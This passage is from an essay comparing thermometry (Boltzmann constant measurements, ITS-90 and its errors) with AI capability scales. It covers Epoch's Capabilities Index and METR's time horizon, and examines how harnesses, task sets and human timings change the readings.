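where R is the resistance and B the range of frequencies that the instrument records. For a 100-ohm resistor at the triple point and a range of 500,000 hertz, the typical voltage is less than a millionth of a volt. Amplifiers add noise of their own, so experimenters feed the signal through two of them and keep only the part common to both outputs. They compare it with artificial noise of known strength from a superconducting circuit. Random errors shrink only with the square root of the measuring time, so even perfect equipment would need about two and a half days to reach 3 ppm.

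The table gives the best result from each method, all published in 2017.

| Method | k (10⁻²³ J/K) | Uncertainty (ppm) | Difference from the fixed value (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic gas | 1.38064878 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Dielectric-constant gas | 1.3806482 | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| Johnson noise | 1.3806497 | 2.7 | +0.5 |

Every result differs from the fixed value by no more than its own uncertainty. The largest gap, between the noise and dielectric results, is 1.1 ppm, or 0.3 mK at the triple point. Regnault's air thermometers had differed by up to 0.29 degrees, about a thousand times as much, though at a much higher temperature.

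The second and third methods hardly affected the number itself. In the usual average, which gives more weight to more precise results, the acoustic result gets 87 per cent of the weight. The other two served mainly as a check for hidden acoustic errors, and they could reveal only large ones. The acoustic and dielectric results have a combined uncertainty of 2 ppm, so comparing them would probably have revealed an acoustic error of 5 ppm but not one of 1 ppm. Yet the uncertainty of 0.1 mK at the triple point is only 0.37 ppm. Confidence at that level comes from the acoustic experimenters' analysis of their own errors and from agreement among acoustic laboratories using different gases and cavities.

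The methods are also not fully independent. Both gas methods rely on the behaviour of dilute gases, and an impurity could affect either, though by different amounts. All three experiments took place at the triple point of water, so a fault common to the water cells would have shifted every result the same way. Laboratories can check for this by comparing cells and analysing the water, whose triple point depends slightly on its mix of isotopes.

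The three experiments were all done at a single temperature, so their agreement supports the value of k but does not test whether degrees are equal elsewhere on the scale. Such a test requires comparing methods over a range of temperatures.

### The International Temperature Scale of 1990

Methods like these are too slow and expensive for ordinary calibration, which follows the International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90). The scale is a list of fixed points with agreed temperatures, such as the freezing points of tin, zinc and silver, and a set of rules for interpolating between them. Over much of the range, a laboratory measures the electrical resistance of a platinum thermometer at the fixed points and uses prescribed equations to convert other resistances into temperatures.

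ITS-90 is designed mainly for reproducibility. Gavioso and colleagues put the uncertainty of the best fixed points at 0.1 to 0.2 mK. Between these points, platinum thermometers that satisfy all the scale's rules can still disagree slightly. Gaiser and colleagues estimate the disagreement at about 0.5 mK near 335 K, so at that precision even the best platinum thermometers do not quite meet Regnault's criterion.

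The scale's designers also tried to match absolute temperature, which metrologists call thermodynamic temperature, as closely as they could in 1990. Later measurements showed how much the two differ. The figures below come from the CCT's *Updated Estimates of the Differences between Thermodynamic Temperature T and the ITS-90*, and a positive difference means that the thermodynamic temperature is higher than the scale indicates.

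| Fixed or reference point | ITS-90 (K) | Difference (mK) | Uncertainty (mK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon, triple point | 83.8058 | −4.21 | 0.15 |
| Xenon, triple point | 161.405 | −7.34 | 0.27 |
| Mercury, triple point | 234.3156 | −2.89 | 0.13 |
| Water, triple point | 273.16 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Gallium, melting | 302.9146 | +3.84 | 0.34 |
| Water, boiling | 373.124 | +9.74 | 0.6 |
| Tin, freezing | 505.078 | +11.5 | 1.3 |
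| Zinc, freezing | 692.677 | +13.8 | 6.9 |
| Silver, freezing | 1234.93 | +46.2 | 14 |
| Copper, freezing | 1357.77 | +52.1 | 20 |

On ITS-90, water boils at 99.974 °C, while the thermodynamic value is about 99.984 °C. The scale's degrees also vary slightly in size. Gaiser and colleagues found that, near the triple point of water, the difference between thermodynamic temperature and ITS-90 grows by 0.132 mK per kelvin, so a degree of ITS-90 there is about 0.013 per cent larger than a true kelvin. Between 100 and 130 K, it is about 0.007 per cent smaller.

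### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

In 1990 thermometrists commonly believed that ITS-90 was accurate to within 1 mK. Gavioso and colleagues describe how this belief turned out to be wrong. One of the sources for the scale below 300 K was a Russian constant-volume gas thermometer, a descendant of Regnault's instrument. Soon after 1990, a recalculation of its results suggested that the scale could be wrong by as much as 10 mK above 80 K, and acoustic measurements later confirmed that it was inaccurate.

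The revision drew attention to the expansion of the gas vessel, which had required Regnault's largest correction. Experimenters had inferred the vessel's change in volume from the expansion of samples of its metal. But metal can expand by different amounts in different directions, and welds can distort the finished vessel as its temperature changes. In a constant-volume thermometer, an error in the volume produces the same proportional error in the temperature. An error of one part in 22,000 would be enough to account for the 7.34 mK at the xenon point. Microwave measurements avoid the problem because they are made on the assembled cavity at the temperature of the experiment.

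Regnault could attribute the disagreement between his mercury thermometers to the glass because he had deliberately varied it. But when his sulphur dioxide and air thermometers disagreed by nearly 3 degrees, he had no equation for calculating how much of the gap each gas caused. Modern experimenters have such an equation and can separately check each quantity in it, such as the pressure, volume, atomic mass and purity of the gas. The German national laboratory corrected its early dielectric results this way, after revising its figures for how much the capacitors shrink under pressure.

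Gaiser and colleagues also looked for errors peculiar to one method. They divided the measurements between 4 and 335 K into three groups: constant-volume thermometers, acoustic thermometers, and thermometers that rely on the response of gas atoms to an electric field. They fitted a curve to each group and found that the curves agreed within the uncertainties of the best experiments. The third group combined the dielectric method with one that measures how much the gas slows microwaves. Both methods depend on the same property of the atoms and differ only in how the experimenter detects it. Regnault relied partly on judgement to decide what counted as one kind of thermometer. Here the equations give a reason for the grouping, since an error in the theory of that property would affect both methods.

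This agreement is better evidence for equal degrees than the agreement at the triple point, because it covers more than 300 kelvins and the methods use different equations for the same T. It is still evidence only if we assume Thomson's 1854 definition, since the methods would agree just as well on the 1848 scale.

Even when the theory behind thermometers is known, finding out why they disagree can take time. According to the CCT's *Strategy Document for Rolling Programme Development from 2025 to 2030+* (2026), different primary thermometers, which measure thermodynamic temperature directly, still disagree above 400 K. New experiments are under way to find out why. In *Highlights of the WG-CTh since 2024*, a CCT working group reported that four laboratories had developed acoustic thermometers for temperatures up to 700 K or 1,300 K.

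### Plans for a successor to the 1990 scale

The CCT's strategy describes ITS-90 as the "backbone" of temperature measurement worldwide, but calls for a review of whether it still meets users' needs. One alternative is to calibrate thermometers directly against thermodynamic temperature. A European project has been testing this between 4 and 300 K by sending resistance thermometers to several laboratories that use acoustic, dielectric and microwave methods. The laboratories do not see the thermometers' earlier ITS-90 calibrations, so they cannot steer their results towards an expected answer, as Braun may have done with his alcohol thermometers. The CCT working group told the committee's May 2026 meeting that the comparison was nearly complete.

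For the same meeting, members drafted *Criteria for the establishment of a new International Temperature Scale* (2026). The draft criteria include new measurements above 400 K by at least two fundamentally different methods, the same requirement that had delayed the new kelvin. For each method, at least one result should have an uncertainty no more than three times that of ITS-90. The criteria also include a study of costs and a replacement for the mercury triple point. Laboratories are mainly testing carbon dioxide and sulphur hexafluoride as replacements. The committee would then survey how many national laboratories can measure thermodynamic temperature directly. If very few can, that would justify a new practical scale.

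## Two scales of AI capability that draw different curves

Two widely used scales of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) produce different curves, and researchers have no counterpart to Thomson's definition of absolute temperature. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines an AI model's scores on many tests into one number, and the highest value rose in a nearly straight line from late 2024 to mid-2026. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. The logarithm of the time horizon roughly tracks the index, so the two scales rank models in largely the same order but differ in which gaps between models count as equal.

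### Building the capability index

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI models, usually by the percentage they get right. Each benchmark can separate models only within a limited range of ability, because early models all score zero on a very hard one and recent models get nearly everything right on an easy one.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into a single scale. Their method, developed at the research group Epoch AI with colleagues at Google DeepMind, assumes that

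score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at x = 0. A model therefore scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability.

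Suppose α is 1 and two models score 88% and 27% on the same benchmark. Solving the formula for C − D gives ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 for the first model and ln(0.27/0.73) = −0.99 for the second. D cancels when we subtract, so the models are about 3 units apart.

The distance between two models on Epoch AI's published scale depends on the benchmark's slope as well as the models' scores. Epoch gives a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Two models scoring 88% and 27% would be 14 points apart on the scale if the benchmark were ARC-AGI and 37 points apart if it were WeirdML.

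Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks connect the rest, much as Wedgwood used a piece of silver to connect his clay scale with Fahrenheit's.

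The scores do not determine the zero or the size of the unit, because adding the same number to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues gave one easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch later set these two models at 130 and 150. This resembles a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, with about 24 new points to each old unit.

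The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Epoch AI justifies this assumption because benchmarks tend to agree. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between their rankings was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that models have different strengths. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their formula predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images.

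By June 2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5, released that June, highest at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. A straight line of 14 points a year fits the successive record-holders since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. (Before then the line was shallower.)

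### Timing people to measure models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and usually gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates by experts or times from its own checks of the task.

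The current set has about 230 tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. A model attempts each one several times through a harness, the software and tools that let it act on a computer, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task and β shows how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives σ(0), or 50%, so h is the time horizon.

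METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. A β of about 0.6 matches METR's figures for this model. With that β, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 will complete 60% of attempts at six-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks. It predicts 80% success at a task length of h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 71 minutes.

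The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, which models usually finish several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

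### The same models on both scales

The two formulas have the same form. In METR's, log h takes the place of capability and log t takes the place of difficulty, but METR publishes h rather than log h, while Epoch publishes capability itself, C. If benchmark difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need, a straight line on Epoch's graph will be an exponential on METR's.

Nothing in the construction of the index guarantees this, because Epoch infers difficulty from the scores of models and does not time anyone. Ho and colleagues checked it against METR's data. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had horizons and tested it on the others. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and the fitted relation was

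h = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with h in minutes. The table applies it to four models whose capabilities are almost evenly spaced on the original index.

| Model | Capability | Step | Calculated horizon (minutes) | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | – | 1.8 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 0.41 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 0.41 | 37 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.43 | 181 | 144 |

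Each step adds nearly the same amount to the index but multiplies the horizon by four to five. When Epoch AI launched the published index, it estimated that about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon.

Either organisation could therefore produce the other's curve by relabelling its axis. If Epoch published 2 to the power of (index/5), its straight line would become an exponential, and if METR published log h, its exponential would become roughly straight. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the logarithm of METR's horizon to put progress "on an approximately linear scale" beside the index.

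The two scales correspond only loosely for models that are close together. Epoch's data put GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 at almost the same value, 150.00 and 149.97, but METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, about twice its figure for GPT-5. This may be partly because METR's tasks are mostly about software, and Claude models tend to be better at programming than their index values suggest. Part of the gap may also be error, since METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives a 95% interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

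### What the assumed curve decides

Under the logistic curve, each additional point on the index multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model starts. The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so a score of 75% gives odds of 3. Five points multiply the odds by about 2.9 on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on WeirdML.

This meaning comes from the choice of σ. Ho and colleagues assumed that a score rises roughly in proportion to capability except where the benchmark is too easy or too hard, and they wanted a simple curve that levels off smoothly at both ends. Other S-shaped curves do this too. The next table compares the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, which comes from the bell curve, and the Cauchy curve, which levels off much more slowly. For each curve, it shows how much capability a model must gain for each step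 up in its score on one benchmark, with the first step's gain set to 1.

| Rise in score | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 88% to 99% | 2.6 | 1.9 | 33 |

The choice makes little difference in the middle of the range. Near the top, the last step can be 33 times as large as the first or less than twice as large, depending on the choice. Epoch reduces the problem by using many benchmarks, so most models have some scores in the middle. It now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

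Comparing benchmarks also gives some evidence about the curve. If the logistic formula is right for two benchmarks, plotting the log odds on one against the log odds on the other should give a straight line. If the formula is wrong, the line would generally bend. Similarly, air and mercury thermometers agree closely between freezing and boiling when both are divided evenly, but they would differ by nearly 4 degrees in the middle if both were divided by Dalton's rule. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula of Ho and colleagues accounted for 81% of the variation on average, which suggests that one shape fits many benchmarks fairly well.

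But even a perfect fit would leave the steps open. Let A = e^C and B = e^D. The formula for the score becomes

score = 1/(1 + (B/A)^α)

This formula predicts exactly the same scores and is about as simple. It is also METR's formula, with A in place of h and B in place of t. On the scale of A, capability would have grown exponentially. We compare a model with a benchmark by subtraction if we use C and by division if we use A, and we can't use benchmark scores to choose between them. Thomson's two scales differ in the same way, since one is a logarithm of the other.

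### What human working time decides

By contrast, the time people take to complete each task already gives METR its horizontal axis. METR uses an assumed curve only to find the task length at which success falls to 50%. It can also do this without a formula, by taking a running average of success on tasks of similar length.

The choice of curve can still change an individual reading. METR tried about a dozen methods on Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon in that analysis. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Very short tasks cause much of the problem. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them, so a few careless failures make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter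 than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.

Errors of this size matter when comparing two recent models, but they are small compared with the growth from seconds to hours. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee replied to doubts about the logistic by pointing out that many curves fit the results and still produce an exponential trend.

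The unit depends on the people METR times. A "two-hour task" takes a capable newcomer two hours, but the best engineers would be faster than the people METR hires, and so would employees who already knew the code. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make the average task about 25% longer.

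Suppose that METR timed a more expert group. If they were twice as fast at everything, every horizon would halve, as if METR had changed its unit. Suppose they also saved proportionally more time on long tasks, so that a task that took the original group time t took them t′ = at^c, for some constants a and c. Then log t′ = log a + c log t, so steps that had been equal on the logarithmic scale would remain equal, but steps that had been equal in minutes would not. The logarithm of the horizon would therefore make a better interval scale, like Celsius, than the horizon itself. This holds only if some such rule connects the times of different groups, and METR lacks human timings for most of its longer tasks.

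Random errors in those lengths also inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest estimates are likely to include many overestimates. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

### A version step larger than all earlier progress

METR's revised time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is 293 minutes. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later, has a horizon of 719 minutes, an increase of 426. If equal numbers of minutes represented equal gains in capability, this one update would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

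The step looks ordinary on the other scales. It is 5 points on the index, compared with about 24 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. It is also 1.3 doublings of the horizon, compared with about 13 since GPT-2, whose horizon in 2019 was around two seconds.

The measurements for these two models are too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 35% shorter, it would be only 174 minutes ahead. But the difficulty does not depend on these measurements. Any quantity that keeps doubling gains more in its latest doubling than in all the previous ones together, so if progress is measured in minutes, AI would match all its earlier progress every seven months.

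One can accept this and say that human labour is the right unit. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. The newsletter Understanding AI treats the horizon as a ratio in this way when it says that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could.

However, the time a person needs may grow exponentially with difficulty. Psychologists often model the logarithm of solving time as depending on the problem's difficulty minus the person's ability. A mathematician may answer in a minute a question that would take a beginner weeks of study, but few people would conclude that the mathematician is thousands of times more capable. If difficulty is proportional to the logarithm of time, METR's exponential trend means that the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete is rising steadily. The data fit both readings, because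 they differ only in which quantity counts as capability.

METR's account does not commit it to treating every minute as an equal amount of capability. METR describes the horizon as a way to turn benchmark results into "an intuitive measure of AI capability compared to humans". It warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because some work requires success rates of 98% or more and a stronger model may fail in ways that take people longer to fix. The results it considers most important are how quickly the horizon doubles and when the trend would reach a month of work, which it puts at 2030. Neither result depends on minutes being equal units of capability, because a prediction about month-long tasks can be right or wrong either way.

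Epoch calls the index linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about, such as METR's horizon, need not be linear in the index. This explains why the two graphs can have different shapes, but not why the index's shape would be the right one. The formula contains no measure of how impressive a gain is. It guarantees only that equal steps in the index multiply the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor.

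In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch's staff described the choice as between a general but abstract number and a concrete but narrower one. This is a fair way to choose a scale for a particular purpose. Someone planning a software project can use a four-hour horizon directly, while someone comparing models across many subjects will learn more from the index.

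### Running out of long tasks

By late 2026 the more concrete scale was reaching its limit. METR's longest task takes people 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fitted the logarithm of the horizon to Anthropic's own version of the index and predicted 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. In May METR added an early version of that model to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Globaia, a website that charts METR's series, puts the April reading at roughly 17 hours. We can't tell from this gap whether the relation between the scales still holds, because METR's tasks are too short to test a horizon of 40 hours.

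Longer tasks are expensive to build and to time. According to the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, many measures that might replace the horizon would not be in human hours. Globaia reports that in a November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR itself used Anthropic's version of the index to follow the trend in benchmarks.

The index has no maximum, but it also depends on having suitable tests. When most models score close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores give little information about its difficulty, which Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate in such cases.

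METR's scale measures difficulty by people's performance, and Epoch's by the performance of other models. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) proposes calculating difficulty from the problem itself. A model sees the start of a sequence, such as a list of Mediterranean countries in clockwise order, and has to find the rule and continue the sequence. The difficulty in bits is the information needed to specify the rule, given the terms shown, plus the logarithm of the number of steps it takes to carry out the rule. Each additional bit doubles the search that a general method would need in the worst case.

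This lets an examiner grade a problem's difficulty before any model has solved it. In a trial with twelve models, success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, and the models' ranking correlated at 0.76 with their ranking on Epoch's index. Hernández-Orallo describes the result as a ratio scale, like the Kelvin scale.

The number of bits still depends on the reference model, the language model used to calculate how much information a rule contains. The proposal also doesn't settle whether ability should be measured by the amount of search or by its logarithm, the number of bits. Ability in bits could rise in a straight line while the amount of search grew exponentially, and Hernández-Orallo chooses to call the bits ability.

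## Regnault's test applied to AI capability scales

Regnault's test requires no theory of what an instrument measures, so researchers can apply it to AI. They keep the same model and the same kind of measurement, change something that should not matter, and check whether the reading stays the same. Changing only the harness raised one model's score on a set of puzzle games from 70% to 100%. Changing the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks shifted METR's time horizons by a factor of up to 2.3, but changed their growth rate by less than 10%.

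### What takes the place of the bath

Regnault put two thermometers in the same bath. In AI testing, the model takes the place of the bath, and the instrument is everything else: the tasks, the harness, the scoring rules and, for METR's scale, the people whose times set the length of each task. If rₐ(m) is the reading that set-up a gives for model m, a scale is comparable if

rₐ(m) = r_b(m)

for every model m and every pair of set-ups a and b of that kind, to within the error of measurement.

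Regnault gave each thermometer its own fixed points, so that a difference in units would not count as disagreement. A tester can use two AI models as fixed points in the same way. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Any two versions of its index that use these values must agree on those two models, so their comparability can only be tested on the other models.

### One model in two harnesses

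ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. To do well, it must carry what it has learnt from one move to the next, and the harness controls what it can carry over.

In July 2026 OpenAI's researchers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material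 instead of deleting it. With this harness, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. Its provider adapter uses the memory features designed by the model's developer. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives a later model's scores at six reasoning settings.

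| Reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

No fixed correction converts one column into the other. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters, partly because the scores are already close to the maximum. In the standard harness it matters a great deal, and the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none, possibly because a model that reasons privately loses those thoughts after each move, while one that doesn't reason privately has to put more into its notes.

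A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows the same gap. ARC Prize listed it at 100% in November 2026, but Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached this score with the provider adapter. In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The harness therefore changed the score by 29.7 points, about four times the 7.6 points that GPT-6.2 Astra gained over GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness.

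The harness can also change the order of two models. Another of Mowshowitz's posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% in the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's list of results puts Fable 5.2 behind Astra, with a score of 97.72%, presumably using its own provider adapter. Mercury thermometers made of different glasses gave different sizes for the same temperature interval, but they still ranked baths in the same order.

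ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models under the same conditions, and the foundation thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter measures how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. This argument resembles the defence of mercury that divides thermometers by type of glass. Readings may well be comparable within each kind, but the user has to decide which kind to trust.

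The division is better justified here than it was with glass. Changing a thermometer's glass leaves the bath as it was, whereas a harness that lets a model remember its plans changes what the model can do. The harness is therefore part of both the instrument and the thing under test. The 30-point gap means that "GPT-6.2 Astra's ability at ARC-AGI-3" has no single value until someone specifies the harness, so neither score need be wrong.

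Even a harness that treats all models alike may favour some of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

Mixing harnesses also distorts estimates of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, but Astra's score was obtained with the adapter. In the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for relying on the higher figure when announcing that the era of artificial general intelligence had begun.

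### Different samples of tasks

If a test measures a general ability, its reading should also hold when the tasks change. ARC Prize applies a rule like this to entries from outside teams. It has a public set of tasks and a semi-private set, which it shows to AI companies only under agreements not to keep the data. It accepts a new score when the results on the two sets differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

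The margins vary because the two sets are not equally hard. On ARC-AGI-3, the foundation expects higher scores on the semi-private games. But GPT-5.6 Sol, in the official harness, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The difference is within the margin and could be chance, or the model could have seen material about the public games in training.

METR's scale has had a larger change of tasks. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR's estimates of the rate of progress rose sharply with the new set. It estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and now grow about tenfold, which shortens the doubling time from 7.6 months to 3.6. Some of that difference may be a real speed-up after 2024. But the old models did not change, so any change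 in their estimated growth came from the tasks and the method.

Anthropic built a near-duplicate of Epoch AI's index by adapting Epoch's code and fitting it to about 300 models and hundreds of largely different benchmarks, most of them internal to the company. Anthropic's version gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140 points, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary. In the original data of Ho and colleagues, that model lies 0.41 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which converts to 139.8 on the published scale. For Claude Opus 4.6, *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a score of about 153, read from Anthropic's graph, while Epoch's index gives about 155.

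The two versions are not independent, because Anthropic took most of its models' scores from Epoch's public data. Differences of two points or less are therefore less impressive than they would otherwise be. The internal and public scores also overlap too little for the two scales to be directly comparable, and a close match for two models may be partly luck.

A cleaner test would split the benchmarks, much as Regnault varied the density of the air:

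1. Divide Epoch's 41 benchmarks at random into two groups with a similar range of difficulty.
2. Fit an index to each group separately, without using any scores from the other.
3. Set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on both.
4. Compare the readings for all the other models.
5. Repeat with many different random divisions.

The pattern of the disagreement matters more than its size. Small gaps in both directions, like those between Regnault's air thermometers, would suggest random error. If the gaps between two half-indices grew steadily for stronger models, the half-indices would differ on the size of the intervals between models.

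Chance alone would produce sizeable gaps between the halves. Each half uses half as many benchmarks, so its random error should be about 1.4 times that of the full index, and the difference between two halves should have about twice the full index's error. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is about 3.3 points either way. If that interval mainly reflects the choice of benchmarks, two halves could easily differ by 6 points on this model, which is about five months of progress. Ho and colleagues also had only about seven scores per model, which leaves fewer than four for each half, so the test would work only for models that many people have tested.

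Splitting the benchmarks by subject would be a harder test. An index built from programming tests, for example, would probably rank Claude models higher than one built from visual puzzles. Random halves would each contain some of both, so these differences would largely cancel. The index could therefore pass the random test and fail the test by subject. It would then be a reproducible average of several abilities rather than a measure of one.

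### Different people

METR's scale depends on whom METR times. In its 2025 paper, METR reported that its staff fixed problems in code they maintained roughly ten times faster than its contractors did. If that ratio held for every task, timing staff instead of contractors would cut GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 14 minutes. That difference is equivalent to nearly two years of progress, but the doubling time would stay the same.

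The staff already knew the code, so the factor is probably smaller for unfamiliar tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried more realistic variations on METR's data. METR treats the average human time for each task as exact, although some averages come from very few attempts and some tasks have only an estimated time. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%.

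METR also averages only the successful attempts, so an attempt abandoned after six hours does not raise the average, even though it shows that the task can take longer than that. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about eight months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

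METR's scale does poorly on Regnault's test if we read it in hours, and fairly well if we read only its rate of growth. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, whose speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are. We can't rule this out with the available data. Suppose the people timed on ten-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those timed on one-minute tasks. From one minute to ten hours is 9.2 doublings, and correcting the error would make it 10.2. A seven-month doubling time would then become about 6.3 months. The error would have to be much larger than a factor of two to change the trend seriously.

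Equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The fitted curve of difficulty against log time is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour are therefore only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

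Fithian's curve weakens the case for treating the logarithm of METR's horizon as an interval scale of difficulty for AI. Like a plot of alcohol against mercury thermometer readings, it does not show that either scale is correct, because the difficulty on the other axis also comes from a fitted formula.

### The acceleration of 2024

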